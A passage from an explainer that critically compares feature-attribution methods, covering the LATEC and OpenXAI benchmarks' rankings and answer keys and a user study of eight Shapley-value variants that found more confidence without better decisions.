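Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice, especially when it is hard to choose a single reference. On images, it had the best average rank for robustness and the second best for faithfulness, behind DeepSHAP. But on point clouds, both KernelSHAP and integrated gradients had better average ranks for faithfulness. Expected gradients came last on all three complexity measures for images, though Klein and colleagues distrust those measures because they treat every pixel separately, without accounting for whether the highlighted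 pixels form a compact region.

On images, expected gradients' lead over integrated gradients is also less clear than the averages suggest. Expected gradients ranked higher on six of the 11 faithfulness measures and integrated gradients on the other five. The two methods used similar amounts of computation (40 gradient evaluations per explanation for expected gradients and 30 for integrated gradients), so the extra computation is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

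### How fair was LATEC to KernelSHAP?

KernelSHAP probably did poorly on images because it had too few samples. Klein and colleagues gave it ten per explanation, which can't determine separate values for the 196 patches in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The package default in the FastSHAP study was 2,440 samples, and even that was probably too few. Integrated gradients also used 30 gradient evaluations, which took at least six times as much computation as KernelSHAP's ten samples.

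Klein and colleagues advise against KernelSHAP for complex, high-dimensional data, but their experiment doesn't show how it would perform with enough samples. They checked whether different settings changed the results for expected gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet, and found that most changes had no significant effect, but they didn't run this check for KernelSHAP.

In the point-cloud tests, each object had 1,024 points, and LIME and KernelSHAP again used only ten samples. Yet LIME had the best average faithfulness rank of all 14 methods, and KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients. Ten samples can hardly identify the important points among 1,024, so these ranks may reflect quirks of the measures more than the quality of the explanations.

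LATEC also removes negative scores from every explanation, because some of its methods produce only positive ones. This treats all methods alike, but it means the benchmark can't show whether SHAP or integrated gradients gets the signs right. Klein and colleagues didn't retrain their models with different seeds, so LATEC tests whether a ranking holds across measures and datasets, but not across training runs.

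### How averaging ranks can change the winner

Ranks make it possible to combine measures with different units, but they discard the size of each difference. They also depend on which other methods take part. In this invented example, higher scores are better on all three measures:

| Method | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Average score | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
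|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | 3.67 |

Method B has the higher average score because it does much better on the third measure. With only A and B in the study, A has the better average rank because it leads narrowly on the other two measures. Adding C and D makes B the winner, even though the scores for A and B are unchanged, because both new methods fall between A and B on the third measure and push A from second place to fourth.

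Repeating the ranking with only the methods of interest shows whether their order depends on the other methods tested. For the four methods in the earlier table, the average ranks on LATEC's faithfulness measures for images are then 1.7 for DeepSHAP, 2.1 for expected gradients, 2.5 for integrated gradients and 3.7 for KernelSHAP. Their order is the same as when the other 13 methods are included.

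Including several similar measures can also give one idea too much weight. Three of LATEC's faithfulness measures change pixels in small steps, and two others correlate the scores with changes in the model's output. Klein and colleagues found that the measures within each group tended to produce similar rankings. Counting each group as a single measure again leaves the order unchanged, with average ranks among all 17 methods of 5.1 for DeepSHAP, 6.9 for expected gradients and 8.0 for integrated gradients.

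Researchers should publish the result on every measure along with the average. They should choose the measures, their weights and the competing methods before seeing any scores.

### What OpenXAI standardises

Many of the differences between studies disappear if everyone uses the same data, models and code. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that provides all three for tabular data. It has seven real datasets and a generator of synthetic ones. Each dataset comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It also includes code for six attribution methods and for measures of faithfulness, stability and fairness. Researchers can add a new method and submit its scores to a public leaderboard.

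The fairness measures compare the quality of explanations for different groups, such as men and women. On census data, SHAP and input times gradient had some of the largest gaps between groups.

For logistic regression, the benchmark treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. The next table shows results for HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 9,871 records and 23 features. The last two columns give the average change in the predicted probability when the researchers perturbed the features a method ranked as important and unimportant, respectively. A good explanation should have a large number in the first column and a small one in the second.

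| Method | Rank correlation with coefficients | Important features perturbed | Unimportant features perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Input times gradient | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

SHAP appears to do badly because the benchmark uses the model's coefficients as the correct answer. Suppose a lender's logit is $2m + r$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $r$ is the debt ratio. For an applicant with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 3, SHAP with a reference of zeros assigns 0 to missed payments and 3 to the debt ratio. The coefficients are 2 and 1, so the benchmark ranks missed payments first, even though this applicant has none. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a method that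 behaves much like SHAP, raises the same objection. Coefficients give every applicant the same explanation, so using them as the correct answer favours gradient methods and LIME.

The perfect score for integrated gradients is also suspicious. With a reference of zeros, the method's standard formula ranks a logistic regression's features exactly as input times gradient does, but input times gradient scored only 0.291. Integrated gradients could hardly match the coefficients for all 1,000 test applicants unless the software reported only the average gradient along the path, without multiplying it by the difference between the input and the reference. Captum, one of the libraries OpenXAI builds on, offers this option. The test therefore seems to compare SHAP with a variant of integrated gradients that measures slopes instead of contributions.

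The two perturbation columns don't depend on the answer key, but they also favour the methods that measure slopes. This is expected if the perturbations are small, because a small change in a feature affects the output in proportion to its slope, however much the feature contributed to the prediction. The test would then measure something different from what SHAP measures.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input. On a log scale where lower is better, integrated gradients averaged about 1.9 for logistic regression, while SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and random scores averaged between roughly 10 and 15. An average gradient is stable here because, for a logistic regression, it keeps the same proportions for every input. SHAP's result probably includes sampling error, which would show up if SHAP were run twice on the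 same input.

The standard errors for HELOC, computed from 1,000 applicants and one trained model, are at most 0.01. The averages are therefore precise for that model, but the methods might rank differently if it were retrained.

Some results on OpenXAI's online leaderboards differ from those in the paper. For the same logistic regression task, integrated gradients still has a rank correlation of 1.000 with the coefficients, but its agreement on the top features and their signs has fallen from 1.000 to 0.469. One possible cause is that the leaderboards explain each applicant's predicted class instead of one fixed class. HELOC's two classes are roughly equal in size, so this change would reverse the signs for about half of the applicants.

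Integrated gradients does much worse on the leaderboard for the HELOC neural network. When important features were perturbed, it tied with the plain gradient for the smallest change in prediction among the six listed methods, at 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the best method. A standard benchmark makes results easier to reproduce, but researchers still need to check the version, the implementation and the definition of a correct answer.

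### Eight versions of SHAP and 37 people

None of these measures shows whether an explanation helps its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit by researchers at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this for eight versions of Shapley values. All eight use the same type of learned explainer and differ only in how they fill in absent features.

The audit used five datasets: maternal health, German credit, HELOC, census income and Feedzai's own card transactions. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees. Then 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed a total of 3,735 cases.

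For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's details. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, along with short sentences describing them. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers assigned the versions at random, included cases with no explanation as a control, and kept the screen layout the same.

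The last three columns of the table show odds ratios for clarity, confidence and accuracy. For clarity, a value above 1 means higher odds of a clear rating than average. For the other two, it means higher odds of greater confidence or of a correct decision than with no explanation. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

| How absent features get their values | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
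|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform: any value in the feature's range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal: taken together from background cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal: drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional: from cases similar on the known features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
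| Counterfactual: from altered cases that reach a target prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered: from background cases with certain predictions | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The version that used a reference of zeros had the best deletion score, but participants rated it the least clear. It also made a typical review 16% longer than one with no explanation. The filtered version had the best insertion score and the second-worst clarity rating. Across all eight versions, insertion and clarity have a rank correlation of about −0.67, though eight points are too few to establish a negative relationship.

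The researchers also analysed individual cases, controlling for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on fewer features, which contradicts the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. However, the screen always showed four features, so we can't infer from this result how people would respond to a shorter or longer list.

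### More confidence without better decisions

All eight versions had confidence odds above 1, but the increase was clear only for some. It was largest for the conditional, counterfactual and averages versions. No version changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The researchers see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system's output too readily.

Two of the three versions that raised confidence most also had the least accurate explainers. The learned explainers agreed with a long KernelSHAP run on the top feature in 53% of cases for the counterfactual version, 63% for the conditional version and 90% for the zero reference. Participants were therefore often more confident after seeing a chart with the wrong feature at the top. These errors also make the versions harder to compare.

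The accuracy result is less certain than the confidence result. For the joint-marginal version, the reported error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would then be right between about 65% and 80% of the time, so the audit doesn't rule out a useful improvement or a moderate harm.

The number of reviews helps explain this uncertainty. The 3,735 reviews would come to 415 per condition if spread evenly over the eight versions and the control, but detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 80% probability takes about 1,250 independent reviews per condition. Reviews by the same person aren't independent. The researchers' statistical model accounts for differences between participants, but the audit included only five professionals, so it can't show much about how experts in particular respond.

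A more direct test of automation bias would examine the cases where the model was wrong. If explanations make people accept wrong predictions more often, people's accuracy should fall on those cases. It may still rise on the others, so an average over all cases can hide both effects.

### Comparing SHAP and integrated gradients with users

The audit did not include integrated gradients, and its LightGBM models have no usable gradients. The survey by Krishna and colleagues included both SHAP and integrated gradients, but it recorded which explanations people preferred, not which ones helped them make better decisions.

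A direct test could use one differentiable model, such as a neural network that predicts fraud. SHAP and integrated gradients would explain the same output with the same reference, and participants would see both kinds of explanation in the same chart, without the methods' names. Each participant could predict how the model would respond to an altered case. This would measure their understanding of the model separately from the model's accuracy.

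Cases in which the two methods rank the top features differently would also be more informative to show users. On an additive model with a shared reference, the methods produce identical charts, so users' answers could differ only by chance. The researcher should report how common cases with different rankings are, since a method that helps only on rare cases will make little difference in daily use.
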